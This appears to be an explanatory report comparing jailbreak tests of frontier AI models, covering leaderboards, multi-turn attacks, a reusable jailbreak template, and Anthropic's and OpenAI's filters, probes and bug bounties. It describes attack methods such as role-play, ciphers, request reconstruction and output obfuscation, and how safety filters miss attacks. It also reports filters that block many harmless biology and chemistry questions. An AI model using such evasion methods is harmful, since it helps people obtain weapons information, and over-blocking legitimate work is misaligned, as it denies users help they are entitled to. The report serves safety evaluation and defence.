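Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what they spent on the random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks the search found. Multiplying each average by that number gives a total of roughly $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

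An attacker doesn't need 63 jailbreaks, and many of the 63 may be close copies of one another. Appendix B of the FAR.AI study therefore models someone who wants just one. This attacker picks variants in random order and tries each on eight questions. If a variant works on at least four, he tests it on more, up to 103 in total, and he stops at the first one that proves universal. (The number 103 comes from a standard calculation. It is enough to limit the chance of accepting an attack whose true rate is only 75% to 5%, while giving one with a true rate of 85% an 80% chance of passing.)

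The expected cost is then a product of four numbers:

*cost = price per question × average questions per variant × variants tried before one succeeds × correction for near-duplicates*

The correction raises the estimated effort of an attack when the successful variants share most of their techniques, because ten versions of one idea give an attacker fewer independent chances than ten different ideas.

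Under this cost model, Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 to break, depending on the domain, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between $307 and $581, excluding biology. An attacker who skips the eight-question screen pays $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. Varying the other assumptions changed the dollar amounts but not the order of the models.

The estimated cost of a jailbreak in a single domain can depend heavily on the method used. By simple division, hacking was Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. In the single-attacker model, it was the most expensive of the four domains where jailbreaks succeeded, at $206. This may be because many of the successful hacking variants were near-duplicates, which simple division counts in full.

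These prices apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and suitable test questions. They exclude the labour of building both and the risk that the company closes the attacker's account after the first few hundred attempts. Timm and colleagues present the figures as a relative measure of difficulty, and they are useful for that, but a stranger could not jailbreak Grok for the quoted $58.

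### What a thousand failures can exclude

FAR.AI recorded no successful attacks on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not calculate a cost per success and instead reported a lower bound of about $14,200. It used the "rule of three", a standard approximation for the highest plausible success rate when every attempt has failed.

Suppose a share *p* of all the variants in the pool are universal jailbreaks for a model. The chance that 1,000 random picks include none of them is (1 − *p*)^1000. If *p* is 1.8%, the share found for Gemini, that chance is about one in 80 million, so luck can't explain the difference between the models. If *p* is 0.3%, the chance is 5%. Finding none in 1,000 picks therefore gives 95% confidence that fewer than about three in 1,000 variants in the pool work.

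But the pool holds more than a hundred million variants, so a success rate of 0.3% would mean more than 300,000 working jailbreaks. If only one variant in 10,000 worked, there would still be more than 10,000 universal jailbreaks, and a search of this size would have a 90% chance of missing all of them. The result shows that the model does not break easily under random search, but a large number of attacks could still work, even among combinations of the same 67 techniques.

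The dollar bound has a similar weakness. Timm and colleagues write that, if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident an attacker will have to spend at least $14,200 to find it, but their calculation bounds the average spend. If three variants in 1,000 worked, an attacker would need about 330 tries on average but would have a 26% chance of succeeding within the first 100. The bound is also the same wherever the search found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 in biology, so it depends on the size of the search and can't show which of the unbroken models is stronger.

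The expert's 500 failed attempts are informative because the same choices worked so often on Grok and Gemini. But the attempts aren't a random sample, so the rule of three applies only to variants this red-teamer would have picked.

Neither search covers attacks outside the pool. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out methods that query a model repeatedly and revise the attack based on its replies. They note that these methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, though they require far more resources. An attack that worked on 70% of the questions in a domain would not have counted, so the press release's subheading, that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once", is true only of universal jailbreaks.

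### The Minimal Standard and newer models

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. Under version 1.0, developers should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that nobody can reliably get usable help with CBRNE weapons or hacking through a known or easily found attack of the tested kinds. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't meet the standard. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems.

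Failing the standard is more informative than passing it. A model that fails is open to attacks that competitors already block with publicly described methods, whereas passing shows only that a model resisted one set of fixed attacks. An overly cautious model could also pass, because all 360 questions are harmful and a model that refused to discuss chemistry at all would get a perfect result.

Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one. It contains just over 1,000 expert-written harmful prompts on CBRNE weapons, terrorism and other crime. A panel of language models grades each answer against a checklist written for that prompt. Each model gets one score for harmful answers and another for refusing harmless prompts, so a developer can't improve a model's overall standing just by making it refuse more.

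FAR.AI promised to update its leaderboard with each major release. In late November 2026, its *News* page still listed no leaderboard post since the launch, although all four companies had newer models. The page summarises a May test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the leaderboard omits. In that test, low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain. A public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model also worked without changes, so an attacker looking for the weakest model would not need to pay even Grok's $58.

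The Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 public benchmarks that the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched on December 1, provides some evidence on newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the benchmarks showed safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakening under sustained pressure.

Google ranks first in the tracker's detailed results on indirect injection. Attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. These results cover a different attack on a newer model, so they don't show whether Google has fixed the weaknesses that FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI companies and developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, though it says it pays for its public tests itself and keeps full editorial control.

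### One template on 23 models

An independent researcher tested a single attack on many models. The attack is a reusable template that combines only techniques that were already public. The researcher came across it in September 2025 while working on something else, and has shared it privately with the developers they could reach.

The test covered 23 models from seven providers and used the 179 questions in ClearHarm, a FAR.AI benchmark of unambiguously harmful requests about CBRNE weapons and hacking. Each model received every question both on its own and inside the template. Where possible, it received them with reasoning switched off (or as low as the service allowed) and then with reasoning set to high. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they were, and only a score of 1 counted as a success.

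On the nine most vulnerable models, the template succeeded on 84–100% of the questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, complied fully, but Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 gave no fully harmful answers. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also gave none. Its API blocked 114 of the 179 templated requests with reasoning off and all 179 with it on. Llama 4 Maverick, an earlier Meta model with open weights and no such filter, answered nearly all the questions.

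Reasoning had mixed effects on the attack success rate. It cut the rate from 99% to 24% for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and from 20% to zero for its successor, K3. In at least 86% of K3's reasoning traces, the model identified the prompt as a jailbreak. But for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 92% to 99% with reasoning. Judging by Google's summaries of their reasoning, the Gemini 2.5 models accepted the template's framing at once and then used the extra reasoning to add detail to their harmful answers.

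Reasoning reduced harmful answers from the later Gemini models but did not make them safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26 of the 29 hacking questions without reasoning and 19 with it.

Grok 4.5 resisted this template almost entirely, giving one partly complete answer about hacking. But FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the same model. SpaceXAI may have blocked this attack specifically, or Grok may handle this style of prompt well. Either way, a model's resistance to one attack is weak evidence that it will resist others, even if that attack has worked on many other models.

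The plain questions also exposed a problem with grading. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of them with no attack, usually adding that the information was well-documented public knowledge. It gave no fully harmful answers inside the template, so asking directly worked better than the attack. Whether those 15 answers were failures depends on what the developer allows the model to answer, which a generic grading scale doesn't take into account.

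### The ten-model study of 2025

In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) compared ten commercial models that have since been superseded. All five researchers worked for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products, and they presented the study at a workshop. They used 180 questions from Scale AI's benchmark and 200 of their own, 50 each on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each model received every question in three forms: plain, disguised by encoding or unusual spelling, and wrapped in nested role-play. Two raters labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.87.

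On the researchers' own questions, the median success rate across the ten models was 33.8% for plain requests, 51.5% for disguised ones and 86.0% for nested role-play. Claude Opus 4 gave unsafe answers 2–28% of the time, depending on the form of the question, and Mistral Small did so 89–96% of the time. GPT-4.1's rate of unsafe answers rose from 27% on plain requests to 84% with role-play.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that safety measures relied on superficial pattern matching. The jump for GPT-4.1 fits both that conclusion and the mismatched generalisation described earlier. But a third of the plain requests also succeeded, whereas plain requests almost never did in FAR.AI's test nine months later. Models probably improved in between, but the questions differed too. A quarter of Kumar and colleagues' own questions tested factual knowledge, while FAR.AI counted only specific guidance towards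 a harmful goal. A rater in the first study could therefore reasonably call an answer unsafe even if it would have scored nothing in the second.

Both studies found large differences between companies, with an Anthropic model among the most resistant, but their rankings of domains differed. Biology was the second easiest domain to attack in 2025, at 65.7%, just behind chemistry. By July 2026 it was the hardest on Grok and Gemini, possibly because their developers had concentrated on biology filters in the meantime.

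### Cisco's multi-turn test

Cisco published its own report, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), on May 27, before the July headlines. Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 adversarial prompts, one at a time. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could read the model's reply and adapt, for example by rewording a refused request, splitting it into parts or escalating gradually. This test included 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or nearly five per conversation.

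Multi-turn success ranged from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. Several models that looked strong on single prompts did much worse in conversation:

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
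| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |

Turning on reasoning halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Cisco's researchers had seen no public benchmark or model card that disclosed this kind of difference. The article also mentions an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, in which multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts.

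Conversation alone may not explain these gaps, since the rates for all three Amazon models fell, Nova Lite's by nearly 35 points. The two tests also seem to have used different prompts, with different categories of harm, so part of each gap may come from the prompts. Conley and Chang describe the design as comparative and don't claim to have isolated a cause.

The test also covers much more than weapons. Single prompts succeeded most often when they involved hate speech, profanity or specialised advice. In the multi-turn test, success rates ranged from under 4% for bomb threats to 61% for murder. Most combinations of model and category contain only five attacks, far too few to estimate how well any one model protects information about biological weapons.

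The 88% in the headline of Constantin's article matches the multi-turn result for Grok 4.1 Fast across all these categories. It is not a success rate for questions about biological weapons.

### Why the findings differ

Cisco's claim that no model is fully resistant means that every model failed at least some of the time. FAR.AI claims that no single attack worked on three-quarters of the questions in any domain. The same model can fit both descriptions.

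For example, suppose a model gives a harmful answer on 11% of attempts, whatever the attack or question, which is about the rate Cisco measured for Claude Opus 4.5. In FAR.AI's screen, about 0.7% of variants would succeed on four of the first eight questions by chance, and almost none of those would then succeed on 12 of the next 24. FAR.AI would therefore report zero universal jailbreaks for a model that had given thousands of harmful answers.

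Which measure matters more depends on what the attacker needs. An attack that works nearly every time helps someone who needs answers to a long series of connected questions. An 11% success rate is high for someone who needs one missing fact, because they can keep trying until they get it.

The tests differ in other ways too:

| Test | Questions | Attacks | What counts as success | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
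| Timm and colleagues | 360 on CBRNE weapons and hacking | 1,500 fixed variants | One variant works on 75% of a domain | Three automated graders, checked against 600 human labels |
| Conley and Chang | Many kinds of harm, including profanity | Single prompts and adaptive conversations | One attack reaches its goal | Cisco's own labels, with no error rate given |
| Kumar and colleagues | 380, mostly on CBRN weapons | Three forms of each question | One unsafe answer | Two raters |
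| The template test | 179 on CBRNE weapons and hacking | One fixed template | One answer with a perfect score | One automated grader |

The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Developers guard less heavily against insults and bad professional advice than against help with weapons, so a test that includes them will find more failures. Differences in grading also contribute. FAR.AI's graders required usable detail and missed nearly a quarter of the answers that humans considered harmful. Conley and Chang reused success labels from Cisco's existing test data without rechecking them, and they caution against reading the rates as an absolute measure of harm.

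The teams' access to the models is harder to compare. Both used APIs, but Conley and Chang say their results describe the behaviour of base models, not of products with system prompts and content filters around them. Timm and colleagues set out to test all of a provider's defences together. Cisco also tested models that were a generation or so older, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, while FAR.AI tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

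The difference in the number of turns should worry the two companies that did well. An attacker who can read a refusal and respond to it has an advantage that FAR.AI's fixed variants lacked, and the tracker's finding about sustained pressure supports this. Neither Timm and colleagues nor Conley and Chang tested Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in adaptive conversations about weapons, so FAR.AI's zeros don't show how those models would hold up against a patient human.

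## Experiments on input and output filters

Unlike outside testers, a developer can run the same attack with its filters on and off to find out which layer stopped it. Anthropic has published two rounds of experiments on Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around its Claude models. Anthropic staff designed the tests and decided what counted as success, so the results are less independent than FAR.AI's, although most of the attackers were outsiders competing for prize money.

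### How Anthropic makes the filters

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a process that begins with written rules and ends with two trained filters:

1. The developer writes a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the filters should allow and what they should block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of the work, gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. The chemical weapons list also explicitly allows high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Without such entries, the filters block too many harmless questions.
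2. A language model with no refusal training writes questions on every category in the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks, some of them very long or spread over several turns.
4. The developer trains a language model on the examples to serve as the input filter. It learns to block forbidden requests, and also requests to answer in a code that nobody could understand without seeing the question.
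5. The developer trains another language model as the output filter.

Both filters also learn from a pool of harmless text. If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real harmful conversations to accumulate.

The output filter has to judge an answer before the model has finished writing it. After each token *t*, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful:

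*p(t) = probability that the whole answer is harmful, given tokens 1 to t*

The service stops the answer if the score *p(t)* rises above a threshold. In an answer about moonberry cake, the score might stay low through a paragraph on the cake's history and rise above the threshold when the recipe gives the weight of flour, so the user would get the history but not the recipe.

The service cannot take back a decision to stop, so a single high score settles the matter, however low the later scores would have been. Sharma and colleagues therefore train the filter partly on its highest score so far:

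*training score = (1 − ω) × p(t) + ω × (highest p up to t)*

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Training can become unstable if it uses only the highest score from the start, because the filter then learns from just one token in each answer.

### The 2025 experiments

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that was made from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and guarded the same model. They invited 405 people to attack it, and 183 actively took part. The attackers had two months to find a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons, and they could earn up to $15,000. An automated grader accepted an answer if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards.

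The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but Sharma and colleagues think many of the high scores came from exploiting the grader, for example with answers that earned points because they were very long.

The researchers traced the apparent complete success of one reported attack to a software fault. The service had continued to send up to 128 tokens after the output filter signaled it to stop.

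The prototype's much larger practical problem was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so its good record came from a system too cautious to sell.

The researchers also replayed a random tenth of the attackers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. A model with no safeguards gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. The rate was probably this low because many attackers had altered the questions until the answers no longer counted as harmful. Refusal training reduced the rate only to 14%. Adding the input filter reduced it to 2%, and adding the output filter as well reduced it to 0.5%.

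Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. They tested it with machine-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, some of which used techniques absent from the training data. The filters cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The chemical weapons filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant. When the researchers used the same method with rules covering all chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

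In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a version of Claude protected by filters answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried, and the 339 who got past at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four entrants cleared all eight questions, but only in the last two days of the seven-day challenge. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play, prompt injection and replacing suspicious words with innocent ones.

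Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, when it could normally have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those users found.

Willison was disappointed that the contests asked for a single universal jailbreak, because an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose this requirement because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with nearly all of them. Their best attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a full answer at each of ten steps, the chance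 of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

This calculation is reassuring about novices, but not about someone who already knows nine of the steps. Some steps were also better protected than others. Only four reports contained an acceptable answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest.

### Judging the question and the answer together

Anthropic kept attacking its own filters and found two classes of attack that worked, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls reconstruction and output obfuscation. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits the request into pieces within a longer harmless text, and the model puts them together. In output obfuscation, the model disguises its answer.

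Both attacks exploit the separation between the input and output filters. Suppose the model uses "pebbles" to mean moonberries and "the shed" to mean the oven. An output filter that checks only the answer would see advice about leaving pebbles in a shed, although the answer is obviously a recipe when read with the question.

The successor therefore uses an exchange classifier, which checks the question and then reads the answer in that context as the model writes it. This also helps against reconstruction attacks, because the scattered pieces often start to look like a cipher once the model begins to assemble them. The researchers didn't need a special training method, since their existing input filters worked well as exchange classifiers.

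To compare the designs, they again paid people to attack them, this time with eight questions about CBRN weapons. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. They found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older pair of filters and two in 226,000 to the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. However, the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run.

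### A cheap screen and a stronger check

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a computationally intensive filter on all of them is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues next built a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier can have a high false-positive rate because its flags trigger a second check rather than a refusal.

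The screening model cost about a third as much per exchange as the larger one, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If the larger model costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is:

*1/3 + 10% × 1 ≈ 0.43 units*

The screen accounts for about 77% of that, so the best way to save more money was to find a cheaper screen. The researchers replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that Claude already computes while writing its answer:

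*z(t) = w · a(t) + b*

Here *a(t)* is the list of activations at token *t*, and *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training. A high *z* means the exchange looks harmful. The calculation takes very little compute. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

A probe that reacted to single tokens would raise many false alarms, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged *z* over the latest 16 tokens during training. They also had to deal with answers that start harmlessly and turn harmful later. For example, two answers might open with the same paragraph on baking, but one continues with scones and the other with moonberry cake, which stands for a harmful topic. Ordinary training would label the shared paragraph harmless in the first answer and harmful in the second, which would teach the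 probe to score it 50%. The researchers instead weighted each token's error by exp(*z̄*), where *z̄* is the averaged score. Tokens that already look harmless then have very little effect on training, and the probe learns mainly from the passages that make an answer harmful.

The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work wasn't in the training data. When each filter was set to refuse 0.1% of the chats in a public collection, the probe did better than the small classifier and almost as well as the larger one. However, it flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

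Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each combination using the same data on which they reported the results, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. However, an unweighted average did nearly as well.

Anthropic also says that activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's final answer. That may be true in practice, but Arditi and colleagues found that strings added to a prompt could interfere with a refusal signal in the activations of open models, which gives some reason for caution.

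### How the successor performed

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system's decision is then based on a sum of the two scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
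|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports that the final system uses roughly 1% as much computing as serving Claude Opus 4, far less than the 23.7% overhead of the 2025 filters.

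The improvement in security is less certain, because testers found so few vulnerabilities in any of the systems. If the final system were exactly as weak as the older pair, testers would still have found at most one vulnerability in its 198,000 queries about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems taken together, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Luck alone would produce a result that good less than 5% of the time. The tests also differed in other ways, because Cunningham and colleagues replaced half of the questions partway through, changed the rewards and put the filters around different versions of Claude.

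Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak, defined here as one that gets the model to answer all eight questions. The one high-risk vulnerability got answers to at least six of the eight, which would have met FAR.AI's 75% threshold if its graders had accepted the same answers. Participants in the bounty for the two-classifier cascade also found no universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

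Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% published in 2025. The drop is smaller when measured against Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older pair, which refused 0.073% of traffic in the table. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% figure comes from a month in which the final system scored real conversations without blocking any.

### Two filters that miss the same attacks

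The benefit of a second filter depends on how much its mistakes overlap with those of the first. If two filters each miss 10% of the same 1,000 jailbreaks, the number that get past both can be anywhere from 0, when the filters have no misses in common, to 100, when they miss the same ones.

If the misses are independent, the second filter catches 90% of what the first one let through. The first misses 100 attacks and the second misses 10 of those, so 10 succeed. If both filters have the same blind spot, they miss the same 100 attacks and the second filter adds nothing. For two filters that each miss a share *m*, the general formula is:

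*share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)*

Here *r* is the correlation between the two filters' misses, which is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both filters miss the same attacks. At *r* = 0.5, 55 of the 1,000 attacks get past both filters, halfway between the 100 that would get past a single filter and the 10 that would get past two independent ones.

Separate input and output filters could easily share a blind spot, such as a cipher that neither can decode. In the replayed attacks from 2025, the input filter let through about one in seven of the attacks that had got past refusal training, and the output filter then let through about a quarter of those.

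Cunningham and colleagues measured how strongly their newer filters' scores were correlated. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's did, although all three filters were trained on much the same examples. This probably explains why adding the probe helped more than adding another classifier.

Even when two filters miss attacks independently, they protect less well against someone who keeps trying. Such an attacker can search for one of the 10 attacks that beat both filters and then reuse it. Zhu and colleagues report that an automated attack published in 2026 nearly always evaded the strongest filters that Anthropic had deployed.

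Anthropic has slower and more powerful classifiers that check finished conversations for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. These don't stop the first harmful answer, but they can expose an attacker before he has asked all the questions he needs to.

Layers can also fail together because of how the company connects them. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biology filters did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, used these platforms to talk to Claude. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. Without logs, the conversations never reached any later review. In the formula, *r* was 1 for that traffic.

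### A filter for conversations about nuclear weapons

Anthropic needed outside help even to write the rules for filtering nuclear weapons information. A developer can't write such rules without knowing which details would help someone build a weapon, and governments classify much of that knowledge. If Anthropic's staff wrote the test themselves, they could check only whether the filter's results matched their own guesses.

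Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the agency had been trying to get weapons information out of Claude in a top-secret environment since April of that year. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared it at a classification level that let it share the list with the company.

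Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. It couldn't share its users' conversations for testing, so it generated artificial ones, ran the classifier on them and asked the NNSA to check the labels. Anthropic and the NNSA repeated this process to improve the results. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 test prompts.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. It labelled the other 5.2% of the harmful prompts as benign (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025).

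These percentages also reveal roughly how many harmless prompts there were. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so if *h* is the harmful share of the test:

*5.2% × h = 3.8%, which gives h ≈ 73%*

Of the roughly 300 prompts, around 80 would have been harmless. By the rule of three, zero false alarms in 80 attempts is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance of raising no false alarms on this test, but would raise about 10,000 on a million harmless conversations.

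The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of real traffic. It flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by news from the Middle East. Another Anthropic tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's red team who didn't know it was running. That is a better test than using prompts written to test the classifier, though the red team's prompts were deliberately alarming and a real weapons-builder's might not be.

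### When hazardous requests are rare

Even a very low false-positive rate can mean that a filter blocks many more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose that 10 out of every million conversations are real attempts to get hazardous information, and that the filter catches 95% of them. It then makes 9.5 true catches per million. If it also blocks 0.05% of legitimate conversations, that is about 500 per million, or 53 for every true catch. The general formula is:

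*legitimate conversations blocked per catch = f × (1 − h) / (d × h)*

Here *f* is the false-positive rate, *d* is the share of hazardous requests that the filter detects and *h* is the hazardous share of all conversations. With the same *d* and *h*, a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.38% blocks 400 legitimate conversations for each hazardous request it detects, and the prototype, with a rate of 44%, would block more than 46,000. If hazardous requests were a hundred times as common, the filter with a rate of 0.05% would detect about two for every legitimate conversation it blocked.

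The contractor incident provides rare evidence of how common such requests might be. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search all 133 million exchanges for harmful biology, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Constantin reports that 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and that all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. If each of the 62 counts as one hazardous exchange, the rate is about one in two million. A filter that wrongly blocked 0.05% of this traffic would have stopped about 66,500 harmless exchanges while catching about 59 of the 62, or more than 1,100 wrongful blocks for each catch.

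This is only a rough guide, because paid contractors may behave differently from the public, Sonnet 5 may have missed some cases, and a high-risk flag does not prove bad intent. Even a human reviewer may find it hard to judge whether a filter was right to flag a request. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which Anthropic's biology filter caught a request for help with a grant application to make a virus more transmissible. The user had ties to a military research institute, but legitimate vaccine research can involve similar methods.

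An average refusal rate over all users doesn't show which users are refused most often. If a filter refuses 0.05% of all conversations, and all the refusals fall on the 1% of conversations that involve advanced biology or chemistry, it refuses 5% of those. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters' false positives were more noticeable on chemistry questions.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic accepted a much higher rate of false positives when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could give significant help to someone developing a weapon. The company didn't yet have a filter precise enough to separate those uses from medicine and teaching. It chose to block many questions that were very likely harmless because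 waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

It also made false positives less disruptive. When the filter triggers, the user gets an answer from Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, instead of a refusal. A student asking about cell division might hardly notice the difference, but the weaker model's answer is little help to a scientist who needs the stronger one.

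On August 7, 2026, Anthropic updated the filter to flag fewer harmless requests. Its staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the filter on new examples. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. If the filter still catches as many hazardous requests, it now blocks about 85% fewer legitimate users for each one it catches. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

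The filter still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Better rules can't fully solve this problem, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. Anthropic therefore vets users through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to some of its other models with looser biology filters. It plans to offer similar access to its most advanced biology capabilities.

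FAR.AI published its leaderboard nine days before the August update, so its finding of no universal biology jailbreaks in Fable 5 applies to the original, wider filter.

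## Bounties and outside tests before release

Developers also invite skilled outsiders to attack a particular system under agreed terms, which cover who takes part, what they can see of the safeguards, what counts as a break and what anyone may say about it afterwards. Anthropic had its Constitutional Classifiers red-teamed in this way. OpenAI has run a series of bounties for attacks on its biology safeguards, and it has let government testers and private firms attack its systems, often before release.

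### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty for safety bugs and handles them in private campaigns, each on a particular kind of harm. In July 2025, it announced its first campaign for biology, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which covered the newly launched ChatGPT Agent. The company wanted people with experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Applicants sent a short summary of their track record and a 150-word plan, and OpenAI also invited people from its list of vetted red-teamers.

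OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer all ten of the company's questions on biology and chemistry. The prompt had to work from a clean chat, so an attacker couldn't first use a long conversation to weaken the model's refusals. The first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts would get $10,000, and OpenAI could pay smaller sums for partial success.

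OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept those prizes but required that the attack not trigger moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five, all on biology, and no longer listed the prize for using several prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned that round into a permanent private programme with rolling applications and doubled the top prize.

| Applications opened | System | Questions one prompt must answer | Top prize |
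|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Ten | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | Five | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 onwards, and GPT-5.5 until July 27 | A predefined set, number not announced | $50,000 |

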